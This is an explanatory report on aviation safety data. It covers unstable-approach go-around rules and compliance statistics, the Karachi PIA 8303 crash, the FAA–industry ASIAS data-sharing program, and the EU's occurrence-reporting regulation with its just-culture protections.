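- the aircraft is on the correct path and needs only small changes in heading and pitch to stay there;
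- its speed is no lower than the reference landing speed, VREF, and no more than 20 knots above it;
- the flaps and landing gear are in the landing position;
- it is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, unless the crew has held a special briefing;
- engine power suits the configuration.

Blajev and Curtis proposed replacing the single gate with three, to be used in all weather. The crew would check the flaps and gear at 1,000 feet and aim to be fully stable at 500. A go-around would become mandatory only if the approach was unstable at 300 feet. They also proposed cutting the speed margin from 20 knots to 10. They offered this version for trial.

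In a hypothetical approach, an airliner with a VREF of 140 knots stays lined up with the runway and close to the correct path.

| Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Descent rate (feet per minute) | Flaps and gear | Thrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 172 | 1,150 | Gear down, flaps still moving | Idle |
| 500 | 158 | 900 | Landing position | Idle |
| 300 | 147 | 780 | Landing position | Normal |

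In cloud, the 2000 criteria require a go-around at 1,000 feet. In clear weather, the crew has until 500 feet to stabilize the approach. By then the only remaining fault is the idle thrust, but that alone requires a go-around.

Under the 2017 proposal, the crew may continue below 1,000 feet if it can still expect to be stable at 500 feet, which requires losing 22 knots. With gear and landing flaps down, an airliner on a three-degree path typically loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile. It covers about 1.7 nautical miles while descending 500 feet, so losing 22 knots is feasible. At 500 feet, the crew is still 8 knots above the target speed. It keeps slowing down, meets every criterion at 300 feet and lands.

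Analysts may also count this flight differently. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach fails a single criterion, but many monitoring programs flag it only if it fails more than one. ASIAS's definition required more than two. This flight fails four at 1,000 feet, so it would count. If its only fault had been idle thrust at 500 feet, the crew would still have broken the go-around rule, but the flight would not have appeared in the ASIAS figures. Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about such approaches if their managers don't want to hear about them.

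### How an unstable approach becomes an accident

An aircraft braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v. Landing at 160 knots instead of 140 therefore increases the stopping distance by 31%, which adds about 600 feet to a 2,000-foot stop. This agrees with an FAA rule of thumb, which adds 300 feet for every 10 knots of excess speed on a dry runway and 500 feet on a wet one.

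Extra height also uses runway. On a three-degree path, an aircraft that crosses the start of the runway 10 feet too high will touch down about 190 feet (10/tan 3°) farther along. A fast aircraft tends to float above the runway before touching down, and each second of floating uses another 250 feet.

Suppose an airliner arrives over a wet runway 20 knots fast and 20 feet high, then floats for three seconds longer than usual. By these rules it needs an extra 1,000 + 400 + 750 = 2,150 feet. If it normally needs 3,500 feet, it now needs 5,650. It will stop less than halfway along a 12,000-foot runway but run off the end of a 5,500-foot one.

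An aircraft lands hard when its vertical speed at touchdown is too high. Just before landing, the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare, and doing this too late causes a hard landing. If the flare starts at 30 feet, stopping a descent of 700 feet per minute takes an average upward acceleration of about 0.07 g. At 1,200 feet per minute it takes 0.21 g, three times as much, and the pilot has much less time to judge the flare.

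Idle thrust is dangerous because jet engines take time to respond. US certification rules allow an airliner's engines up to eight seconds to produce enough power to climb properly. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute would lose 200 feet in that time. Blajev and Curtis chose a 300-foot gate partly because it would still leave a margin after that loss.

### Where the 97% comes from

Blajev and Curtis write that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97% of them to landing. They took these figures from earlier work, including a 2011 review by Burin of the Foundation, so the often-quoted 97% is at least 15 years old. Airlines and agencies that had tracked compliance told the project privately that 3 to 5% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around.

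The project's own flight data provide a rough check. Analysts found just over 1,500 go-arounds in almost 500,000 flights, a rate of 0.29%. If 3.5% of approaches were unstable, compliance would have been only about 8% even if every go-around had followed an unstable approach. It must have been lower, because crews also go around for other reasons, such as a vehicle on the runway. The calculation assumes that these airlines had a typical share of unstable approaches, but compliance would still be low if they had only half as many.

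Many managers don't seem to know this. In a second survey, of 128 airline managers responsible for these policies or for checking daily operations, only 34 would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%. The 54 who answered a question about their own company's flight data reported an average of 44%. Some may have worked at unusually compliant airlines, but 44% compliance would mean more than 150 go-arounds per 10,000 flights from unstable approaches alone, over five times the total go-around rate in the project's data.

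Those who answered were probably the more interested managers. The survey page had 880 visits, and only 164 people finished the questions.

### Why pilots said they landed

The Presage Group, a consultancy, ran the pilot survey online and recruited participants through airlines, pilot associations and social media. In total, 2,340 pilots from around the world completed it. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) described the survey in June 2013, so the answers are several years older than the 2017 report.

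Pilots described their last unstable approach at or below the height where the aircraft should have been stable. Some had only gone around in the previous five years, and some had only landed. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had done both to describe one event or the other. Here are the results for those two groups, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Average answer | Recalled going around | Recalled landing |
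| --- | --- | --- |
| Instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Was confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Was tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Agreed with the company's rules | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Of the six differences, only those in perceived risk, gut feeling and later regret were statistically significant. Pilots who landed had thought the approach was manageable, but they were no more tired and no less sure of their skill than the other pilots. Both groups rated company pressure to land as very low.

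The pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier on average, so their memories had time to shift to fit the outcome. A pilot who landed safely may remember less danger than she felt at the time. Random assignment helps less than it appears to because it determined which event a pilot described, not what the crew had done.

The two groups also differed greatly in size. One contained 16% of the whole sample and the other 36%, although random assignment normally produces groups of similar size. Pilots based in Asia made up 27% of the first group and 14% of the second. Perhaps pilots who had to recall a go-around gave up on the survey more often. The comparison is still useful, but it isn't quite the experiment that Blajev and Curtis describe.

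They also conclude that in most crews that landed, nobody decided to continue and "it just happened". That seems overstated, because 59% of pilots assigned to recall a landing said they had made the decision themselves. However, fewer than half said the crew had discussed going around.

### Is the rule sound?

The traditional view is that the rule is right and crews should obey it. *Unstable* (Werfelman, 2019) reported that the NTSB urged pilots of every kind of aircraft that year to follow their stabilised-approach procedures. In 2013, AeroSafety World called the failure to go around the "no. 1 cause of runway excursions", accidents in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway.

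A Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions found that 48% of those on landing had followed an unstable approach. Let e be this share, and let u be the share of all approaches that are unstable, about 4%. An excursion is then more likely after an unstable approach than after a stable one by a factor of

(e/u) / [(1 − e)/(1 − u)] = (0.48/0.04) / (0.52/0.96) ≈ 22.

Estimates differ for overruns, where the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. The Foundation's study found that 63% followed unstable approaches, which gives a factor of 41. Boeing examined overruns from 2003 to 2010 and found 32%, which gives a factor of 11. All these factors are probably too high. Investigators examine the approach before an accident far more closely than monitoring software checks an ordinary one, so they find more faults. Tailwinds could also cause both the unstable approach and the overrun. But such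 errors would have to be very large to account for a factor of 11.

The absolute risk is still tiny. Suppose that one landing in a million ends in an excursion. In a million approaches, the 40,000 unstable ones would account for 0.48 excursions, or 12 per million unstable approaches. A pilot who flies 300 times a year would have about 12 unstable approaches a year and 360 in a 30-year career. If she landed from all of them, her chance of running off a runway as a result would be about 0.4%, so hardly any pilot will learn from experience that the rule is worth following.

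This helps to explain why many pilots think the rule is too strict. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*, a pilot admits to landing even though he was still banked at his company's 500-foot gate, knowing he would be stable by 400 feet. He thinks most pilots continue unstable approaches because they don't find the rules credible. The survey only partly supports him. In a hypothetical exercise, pilots said they could correct excess speed and descent rate until about 500 feet, lower than the 1,000-foot gate that applies in cloud. But among the randomly assigned pilots, those who landed agreed with their company's rules about as much as those who went around, so doubts about the rule may be common without determining who breaks it.

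The pilots' argument would be stronger if they reliably picked out the dangerous approaches. They did respond to the weather. Pilots who went around reported a contaminated runway (wet or icy, for example) twice as often as those who landed, 12% against 6%, and poor visual reference almost twice as often. But excess speed was about equally common in both groups, at 58% and 63%, and 47% of each reported a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute. The survey recorded only whether pilots exceeded these limits, so those who landed may have exceeded them by less. Even so, the survey offers little evidence that crews take enough account of speed, which matters a great deal on a short runway.

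Airlines could test the lower gate with recordings they already have by comparing flights that became stable between 500 and 300 feet with flights that were stable earlier, on the same runways and in similar weather. If the flights that stabilized later touched down no farther down the runway and no harder, the 500-foot limit would be hard to justify.

The best argument against strict enforcement is that going around is dangerous too. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. A short-haul pilot goes around only once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Go-around accidents are rarer than landing accidents, but they kill more people on average.

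If crews went around after every unstable approach, go-arounds would be about 14 times as common. Of the current 29 per 10,000 flights, an estimated 12 follow unstable approaches (3% of 400 such approaches). Full compliance would raise that 12 to 400 and the total to 417. Each additional go-around would add work for controllers, who must keep the climbing aircraft away from others that are taking off.

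At the invented rate of one excursion per million landings, this would be worthwhile only if the chance of an equally serious accident during a go-around were below 12 in a million. The project's data can't show that the risk is that low. Its reviewers examined 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports and judged 18 to be high-risk, but they didn't choose the cases at random. Even if all 1,500 go-arounds in the flight data ended safely, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 2,000 accidents per million go-arounds.

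The 64 cases suggest that go-arounds could be made safer. Crews delayed the decision to go around in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate-risk ones. High-risk go-arounds were also more likely to surprise the crew and less likely to come after an unstable approach. A crew that has prepared to go around at a fixed height is therefore probably safer than these cases suggest.

Blajev and Curtis argue that deciding to go around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents, but this estimate is doubtful. They multiply 83%, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided, by 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing. Runway excursions are only about 33% of accidents, so 27% would be a better estimate unless go-arounds would prevent other landing accidents equally often, as one analysis they cite suggests.

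A 300-foot gate that crews respected would probably prevent more accidents than a 500-foot gate that they ignore. But pilots who now allow themselves another hundred feet below the gate might do the same at 300 feet, where they have less room to recover. No gate would prevent the 52% of landing excursions that followed a stable approach, because in those cases the problem began during the landing.

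### What airlines changed

Some operators have adopted the three gates with changes. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3*, a pilot writes that he moved the lowest gate to 200 feet, where his crews already practised go-arounds. He would also go around at 1,000 feet if the flaps and gear weren't set, which the proposal doesn't require.

Airlines have also changed what pilots say to each other. Traditionally, the monitoring pilot speaks up only if something is wrong, so silence could mean that all is well, that he hasn't noticed a problem, or that he doesn't want to contradict the captain. With active callouts, he has to say "stabilized" or "not stabilized" at each gate on every approach. In the survey, 56% of pilots who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who landed. This difference may exist because colleagues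 spoke up on the worst approaches, but *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, a study of near misses, also identified communication and monitoring as key to managing an approach.

The third change is a no-fault policy, under which the airline promises not to blame pilots for going around. This probably has limited benefit, because few pilots feared blame. In each survey group, 3 to 7% said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach.

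Cockpit alerts can warn a crew even when no colleague is willing to speak. Honeywell's SmartLanding checks the approach angle, speed and flaps, and announces "Unstable, Unstable" by 300 feet. An Airbus system compares the aircraft's energy with the runway available and warns the crew if the runway is too short. Blajev and Curtis thought such alerts might be the most effective remedy, though they inferred this largely from the survey's psychological findings.

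Evidence about results is limited. A couple of airlines told the project that their compliance rates were close to 100%, which suggests that the industry's rate isn't inevitable, but they spoke off the record. *Stable Approach Guidance* (2025), from the aviation consultancy WYVERN, says many operators have succeeded with stricter criteria, clearer callouts and no-fault policies, but it still calls the go-around rate from "grossly unstable" approaches unnecessarily low. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST, 2024) also continues to treat the go-around as a primary defence for pilots and controllers.

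### Karachi, 2020

On May 22, 2020, Pakistan International Airlines flight 8303 approached Karachi far too high. The pilots of the Airbus A320 lowered the landing gear at 7,221 feet, about 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, according to AIN's *AAIB Releases Preliminary Report on PK8303 A320 Crash* (2020). A three-degree path would have put them at about 3,200 feet at that distance. The controller suggested flying a circle to lose height and later twice suggested breaking off the approach, but the pilots continued.

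The aircraft's landing gear was up again by the time it touched down. The landing damaged both engines, which lost their oil and failed after the crew went around. The aircraft crashed into a residential area, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground, according to the encyclopedia article *Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303*.

Investigators then reviewed the captain's flights from the previous 12 months and found many events for high speed, steep descent and long landings, as well as ground-proximity warnings. He had continued several unstable approaches and never gone around, according to The Friday Times' *2020 PIA Crash In Karachi Was Due To Pilot Error*. The airline was analysing less than 5% of its flight data, and its safety department had no dedicated analyst. According to AeroInside's *PIA A320 at Karachi on May 22nd 2020 impacted residential area*,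 the final report lists the poorly run monitoring program and the regulator's failure to get it improved quickly enough among the contributing causes.

If the captain had ten unstable approaches that year and the airline analysed a random 5% of flights, it would have had a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. It would have needed to analyse nearly every flight to notice a pattern, and even then de-identification could have hidden that one captain flew all ten approaches.

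But the captain's record might have stood out less before the crash than it did afterward. If crews continue 97% of unstable approaches, a typical pilot with ten of them would have a 74% chance of having continued all ten. The speed and descent events would have been better evidence that this captain was unusual, but only if the airline had known how many such events its other captains had.

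## Pooled airline data in the ASIAS partnership

An airline that analyses every flight can compare its captains with one another, but its own data can't show whether they are all unusual for the industry. The airline may also fly to an airport too rarely to notice a problem there. US airlines joined Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to overcome both limitations.

### What ten airlines can see that one can't

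If a badly designed arrival route sets off a particular cockpit alert on one flight in 2,000, ten times the normal rate, an airline with 1,000 arrivals a year on that route would expect an average of half an alert a year. It would have a 61% chance of getting none in a given year, and would probably attribute a single alert to chance. Ten such airlines would expect five alerts a year between them. At the normal rate they would expect 0.5, and would get five or more in only about one year in 6,000.

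However, a larger pool of data contains more coincidences. Analysts who check 500 airports for 20 kinds of event make 10,000 comparisons, so chance alone should produce one or two clusters like this every year, even if the odds in each comparison are only one in 6,000. Analysts need more data or a plausible cause before treating a cluster as real.

If only one airline gets the alerts, that airline should probably act, but if all ten do, the FAA probably should, because it can redesign the route.

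### Who holds the data

Airlines didn't want competitors or the FAA reading their safety records, so they needed a third party to hold the data. They accepted MITRE, which runs a federally funded research center for the FAA. ASIAS stresses that MITRE has no commercial interest in the data. Each participant signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE on how it will collect, store, use and release the data. The airline still owns what it submits, and no other participant can look at it directly. Airlines remove crew and company names before sending anything, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013).

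At first, airlines would take part only if their flight data also stayed on servers in their own data centers, according to a report to Congress (FAA, 2020). With this setup, analysts can run the same query on every server and collect only the totals. But it made the analysis inefficient, and as the airlines came to trust the program, they agreed to move to a central system.

Pooled totals can still reveal an individual airline's data. Suppose two airlines operate all 10,000 flights to an airport in a year, and the pooled data include 50 unstable approaches. If one airline had 10 of them in 6,000 flights, it can work out that the other had 40 in 4,000. Aggregation therefore protects airlines only where enough of them contribute, and at many small airports one or two airlines operate all the flights.

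For most of the program's history, an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every analysis. The board sent the findings to a safety team, usually the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which decided whether to act. In 2024 ASIAS became part of the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which succeeded the board. ASIAS calls USAST the "Aerospace" Safety Team.

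Under the new arrangement, an ASIAS working group first assesses a possible problem and shares its assessment with the US Safety Assurance Team. That team decides whether to enter the problem in its registry and study it further.

Accident investigators had to negotiate for access too. The NTSB reached an agreement on it in 2012.

### Studies, monitoring and benchmarks

Directed studies are one of the three main kinds of work that ASIAS analysts do. Each is a long investigation of one problem and its causes, such as why crews stray from their assigned departure routes. By January 2013, after more than five years, analysts had completed only seven of these studies.

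Monitoring covers risks the industry already understands. Analysts repeatedly calculate the same measures, such as the rate of unstable approaches, to see whether a risk is growing and whether an earlier fix worked.

Since 2010, ASIAS has also offered benchmarks, which let an airline compare its own rates with the combined rate for similar airlines. Airlines look these up on a password-protected website. To see why a benchmark is useful but easy to misread, take the airline whose recordings showed 156 high descent rates per 10,000 flights, and suppose that the industry's figure is 84. The airline looks almost twice as bad as the norm. But perhaps every airline, including this one, has 300 events per 10,000 flights at airports with steep approaches and 60 elsewhere. If this airline makes 40% of its flights to the steep airports and the industry makes 10%, then

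0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 60 = 156 and 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 60 = 84.

An airline whose crews fly as well as everyone else's would need benchmarks for each airport to find this out. Those benchmarks are the most likely to reveal a competitor's figures.

Exceedance rates depend heavily on the threshold, so analysts have to apply one definition to all the recordings rather than add up the airlines' own counts.

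Crew reports are harder to standardize, because airlines sort them into different categories and the location often appears only in the narrative. MITRE sorted the reports into a common set of categories, using software to help classify them and extract the places they mention. Because reporting is voluntary, MITRE treats the reports only as "indicators of potential risk", to use alongside other data.

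### How many airlines, and how much of their flying

More than 220 operators have signed agreements with ASIAS. ASIAS dates its start to October 2007, when seven airlines had signed. But McCollum reports in the MITRE article *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that four airlines initially agreed to share data, and the DOT Office of Inspector General counted 11 original members. Some airlines may have signed before they were ready to send data, which would explain the gap between seven and four. The auditors wrote that MITRE "inherited" ASIAS, so the 11 may include members of an earlier project.

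The current totals are easier to reconcile. McCollum gives 250 participants, including 46 airlines and over 165 from general aviation (private and business flying, flight schools and so on). The NTSB gives more than 250, including 45 airlines. Both totals include manufacturers and associations, whose business isn't operating flights. ASIAS counts "dozens" of such organisations separately from its 220 operators, so its figures also add up to roughly 250.

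The number of airlines in ASIAS has hardly changed since January 2013, when it was 44. Nearly all the growth since then has come from business jets, flight schools and helicopters. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported 41 airlines in September 2020, which the FAA estimated accounted for 99% of airline operations.

That percentage measures how much of the flying member airlines do, not how many flights ASIAS has data on. In 2013 the members made 95% of US airline flights, but ASIAS had flight recordings from about 41%. Only 24 of the 44 member airlines were sending recordings. Some older aircraft couldn't record the data, and one airline collected only 60 to 75% of its recordings each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download them all.

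MITRE thought 41% was enough to represent the industry as a whole, but was more concerned about the airlines and aircraft that were missing. ASIAS had no recordings from several aircraft types that each made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year, including small turboprops such as the Saab 340. Analysts could have used millions more jet recordings to study jets more precisely, but not to learn about the Saab.

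The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 had shown why the gaps mattered. Colgan didn't have a fully working flight data program when the turboprop stalled, and the NTSB noted that the company might have benefited from what other airlines knew about the aircraft, including its stall warnings.

ASIAS had recordings from over 9 million flights in January 2013 and more than 31 million in March 2020, when it also had 500,000 reports from pilots, controllers and others.

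### Joining the records of one flight

For its first eight years, ASIAS kept these sources largely separate. Suppose a crew receives a late instruction, rushes the approach and gets a traffic alert. The pilots' report describes the confusion, the recording shows their speed, radar shows the other aircraft, and the controller's report explains the instruction. If the flight numbers and dates have been removed from all four records, an analyst can't tell that they describe the same event.

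In 2015 the participants agreed to "fusion", or linking the records of each flight. Analysts start with a "threaded track", a single path from takeoff to landing that software assembles from many radars' data. They then attach the flight recording, the reports, the weather and sometimes the controller's voice recording.

The FAA says the details of each flight are encrypted and removed before the data are fused. Encryption can let a computer match records without showing anyone the flight number, if the same flight always produces the same code. But a fused record is harder to anonymize than its parts. Anyone with the exact path and time of an approach could probably find the flight on a public tracking website, which helps explain why airlines and unions took years to agree.

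Building the system took even longer. ASIAS had a working prototype by 2016 (2017 according to the FAA), but in 2020 staff were still merging data through what the FAA called "a manual and laborious process".

The best public example of the method is a 2021 study of faults in the instrument landing system, the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. In ASIAS's view, the study was possible only with fused data. For example, a flight recording may show an autopilot following a beam that suddenly bends, while radar shows whether another aircraft was near the transmitter at that moment. After the study, the FAA published a safety alert about these faults.

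### Terrain warnings in Northern California

ASIAS's first completed study began after pilots flying in Northern California reported an increase in terrain warnings that seemed false or too cautious. Crews that repeatedly get warnings about hills they can see and are safely above may react more slowly when the danger is real.

Analysts combined several kinds of data to find out what triggered the warnings when aircraft weren't at risk. The study finished in 2008, so they must have combined the data more loosely than flight-level fusion does. They then used the findings to look for other places in the country with frequent warnings. In response, CAST adopted three measures in 2009, which were its first based on ASIAS data.

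A single airline could have collected complaints from its own pilots, but it would have struggled to show that the problem existed across the country. The FAA designed the remedy to reduce or eliminate unnecessary warnings, but the evidence that it worked is weak because the published accounts don't give the rate of warnings before and after it.

The confidential data also led to few fixes in these years. CAST adopted 76 safety measures between 2007 and the 2013 audit, and the auditors traced five of them to that data. In its reply to the audit, the FAA credited ASIAS with helping it and CAST to adopt 16 "major safety initiatives". CAST had adopted some new measures while the auditors were finishing, and the FAA may have counted any measure that ASIAS supported. Five is therefore probably the better guide to how many measures had come from the airlines' confidential data by then.

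In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident or incident prompting them. They addressed aircraft straying from satellite-guided departure routes, which can bring two aircraft too close together.

### Runway 16R at Denver

ASIAS began studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008. Airliners were getting resolution advisories at places such as Denver, where aircraft approach the parallel runways 16L and 16R side by side.

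TCAS predicts collisions from the current motion of both aircraft. It has no data on which runway each is heading for, so it may warn of a collision between two aircraft that are about to line up safely on parallel paths. Even an unnecessary advisory is dangerous, because the crew has to climb or descend immediately in busy airspace. But the advisory may be correct if one of the pilots has overshot the turn.

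In 2022, ASIAS analysts helped a joint FAA and industry team assess the collision risk at Denver. The FAA then adopted a new approach to runway 16R, angled three degrees away from the usual straight line. This adds about 1,600 feet between the two paths at five nautical miles from the runway and 3,200 feet at ten. The added space is greatest far from the airport, where aircraft are still turning to line up.

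ASIAS calls the change the culmination of a decade of work. Noticing the problem can't have taken most of that time, since resolution advisories are among the easiest events to count. Whatever caused the delay, pilots kept using the old approach for years after the industry recognised the risk.

The new approach very likely helps because of its geometry, but ASIAS hasn't published advisory counts from before and after its introduction. A good test would compare the change in advisories at Denver with the change over the same years at another airport that has closely spaced runways and uses the old kind of approach.

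### The 83% claim

In the fall of 2007, CAST reported that the fatal accident rate had dropped by 83%. ASIAS could not have contributed to that drop, because it started that same season and finished its first study the following year. At most, the figure is evidence that CAST's work in its first decade, which relied mainly on studying past accidents, helped.

It isn't clear which measure fell by 83%. McCollum quotes Edward Walsh, MITRE's ASIAS program manager, who gives the same figure for a drop in "fatality risk". Measures of fatality risk usually account for the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills 2 of 200 passengers counts for far less than one that kills all 200. An accident rate counts both crashes equally. The two measures would fall by the same percentage only by coincidence.

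The number is also much less certain than it looks. Suppose US airlines make 11 million flights a year. At the 1997 rate of 0.3 fatal accidents per million flights, they would have about ten fatal accidents in three years. If they have only two, the rate appears to have fallen by 80%. But a count of two is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 accidents per three years, so the real fall could be anywhere from 27% to 98%. A baseline that included 1996, an exceptionally deadly year, would also exaggerate the improvement.

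CAST probably deserves some of the credit, but so do better warning equipment and newer aircraft, and there is no comparison group of American airlines that did not follow CAST to separate their effects.

CAST next aimed to halve the rate again by 2025. On the same assumption about traffic, an 83% fall leaves about one fatal accident every two years, and halving that rate leaves about one every four. Telling those two rates apart would take decades of flying. Rates of terrain warnings or resolution advisories would show much sooner whether ASIAS is working.

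### What the auditors wanted

Congress ordered the first audit of ASIAS after the Colgan crash. The auditors, who worked from May 2012 to September 2013, thought the FAA had made significant progress, but they had two main complaints.

At the time of the first audit, ASIAS wasn't yet the predictive tool the FAA had promised. Analysts mostly studied problems that people had already raised. The plan then was for software to detect unusual trends automatically from 2014, search for unusually risky flights from 2016, and estimate how likely each kind of dangerous situation was by 2018. At the second audit, in 2021, the FAA didn't expect to fully integrate predictive capabilities until 2025.

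The other complaint was that FAA inspectors, who oversee the airlines, couldn't see what the pooled data showed. Only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential part. The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) said that national trends would improve their work. That is 45% of everyone who replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Over a third of those who replied had never heard of ASIAS, which suggests that the FAA wasn't making much use of it.

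The FAA replied that airlines had never shared this data for use in surveillance, and that the program depended on their willingness to take part. This is a good reason to keep one airline's records from another airline's inspector, but a much weaker reason to withhold national trends, which were all the auditors were asking for. Inspectors can already look at trends in their own airline's flight data. Unlike the airline's safety manager, though, they have no benchmark for checking whether, for example, 156 high descent rates per 10,000 flights is unusual.

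Even if inspectors knew the national figure, the law and an airline's agreements would still limit what they could do with its voluntary data. The airline might reasonably worry that inspectors would use the figure to decide where to look for violations, but they would then be looking for a problem that the industry itself considers important.

The FAA repeatedly agreed with the auditors. After the 2009 audit of crew reporting, it promised to send national trends to inspectors by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. In 2013 it accepted all four new recommendations and said it would identify useful trends by September 2014. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that inspectors still had no access to national trends. The FAA accepted the 2021 recommendations too, and gave completion dates.

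The 2021 auditors also criticised the FAA for lacking a robust way to prioritise requests for analysis. With so few in-depth studies, a poor choice could leave a serious hazard unexamined for years. The board could have scored each request by how often the event occurred and how bad the result could be, then revised the scores whenever new data arrived. Those revisions could have addressed the FAA's concern, raised a year earlier, that strict objectives and long schedules might make it harder to respond to new dangers.

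### Modernisation and the Palantir project

The FAA planned to replace the 2007 system with "ASIAS 2.0", which would store data centrally and fuse it automatically, starting in 2021. In the ASIAS timeline, "enhanced, modernized" capabilities begin in 2025, the year by which the FAA had expected to finish adding prediction.

Part of the plan was to use software to analyze the crew reports, because nobody can read 500,000 narratives for each new question. In 2020 the FAA proposed using topic modelling, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and machine learning to sort reports into known events such as altitude deviations. ASIAS now uses artificial intelligence to look for patterns in its data, but it doesn't specify whether this includes large language models.

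A language model could probably recognise an altitude deviation even if the pilot never used the term. But if analysts switch to a better classifier without also running it on the old reports, they can create a false trend, just as they can by changing an exceedance threshold.

The FAA also works separately with the software company Palantir. In 2021, Palantir announced a contract worth up to $18.4 million for the FAA to use its Foundry software in aircraft certification, including monitoring the Boeing 737 MAX as it returned to service. After an airliner and a helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the FAA began using Palantir's tools to review a wider range of safety data.

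The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026) puts the cost of the newer work at nearly $4 million. Foundry searches hundreds of thousands of records from government agencies and other sources for patterns in runway incursions, incidents in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is somewhere it shouldn't be. Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026) reports that the project had sped up over the previous five months because of money from the 2025 federal spending law.

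An FAA official told Politico that the data had always existed but that the agency had kept it in separate "silos". This is surprising because the FAA had helped to create ASIAS, a program for combining safety data, 19 years earlier. In 2013 ASIAS already drew on 142 databases and other sources that weren't confidential.

In the project's one quick result, the FAA banned side-by-side landings at San Francisco after Foundry identified safety problems there, which The Independent describes only as "unspecified". The work at Denver took a decade, but a new approach procedure is far more complicated than a ban. A ban can also reduce the number of aircraft an airport can land in an hour, and outsiders can't judge whether this one was worth it without knowing what the problems were.

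Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, welcomed the project but warned against relying on it too heavily. The software looks for recurring patterns, so it couldn't have prevented the March 2026 accident at LaGuardia, in which an airliner hit a fire truck and both pilots died.

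## European occurrence reporting and Data4Safety

European law requires much of what US airlines do by agreement. Aviation staff must report a long list of events, airlines must monitor recordings from their larger aircraft, and countries must send the reports they collect to a shared database. People who report get legal protection. The main rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015.

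### Who has to report, and how fast

The regulation covers any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if left uncorrected. Staff must report an event if it may represent a significant risk and falls into one of the listed categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists these in detail. For flight crews, they include hard landings, resolution advisories, fatigue, any rejected takeoff, and approaches continued against the airline's stability criteria.

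Altitude deviations, which Europeans call level busts, are on the list too. The captain who descended to 10,500 feet instead of 11,000 would therefore have to report it. The duty would pass to the first officer, as next in command, only if the captain were unable to report. The controller would have a separate duty to report an aircraft that strayed from its clearance. Designers, mechanics, airport safety staff and ground handlers have similar duties in their own fields.

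Employers send most reports to the national aviation authority. Some companies report instead to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) because it certified or approved them.

| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Employee reports to the employer | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| Employer reports to the national authority or EASA | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
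| Employer sends its first analysis and planned remedy, if it finds a risk | 30 days after the employee's report |
| Employer sends its final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the employee's report |
| Country sends the report to the central repository | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

The employer must also carry out the remedy and check that it works. If the authority thinks the remedy is inadequate, it must make sure the employer does more. An ASAP committee, by contrast, can only recommend changes to an airline.

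Companies, countries and EASA must each also run a voluntary channel for events that aren't on the list and for people who have no duty to report, such as the first officer in this case. Companies must pass on any voluntary report that may reveal a risk. These reports are hard to count, though. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) describes a workshop where 14 of 39 participants from national authorities said their country's database didn't separate voluntary reports from mandatory ones.

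### Protection and its exceptions

The regulation's protections follow a principle called "just culture". Front-line staff should not suffer for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. In practice this means three things:

- an employer may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter disclosed;
- a country may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only from a report;
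- if a disciplinary or administrative case goes ahead anyway, nobody may use the report against the reporter or anyone mentioned in it.

The two exceptions are wilful misconduct and cases where someone severely disregards an obvious risk and shows a "profound failure of professional responsibility", causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety.

These protections don't override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to bring a case. Accident victims can also sue under national law. Countries can extend the protections to criminal and civil cases.

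In some ways a European pilot is better off than an American one. Her protection doesn't depend on a committee accepting her report or on completing a training session. The captain's report also protects the first officer, whereas under ASAP he may have to file his own. But a European pilot who deliberately hides a listed event can be penalized for not reporting it. The threat of a penalty probably does little when nobody else noticed the event, which is also when a report would be most useful.

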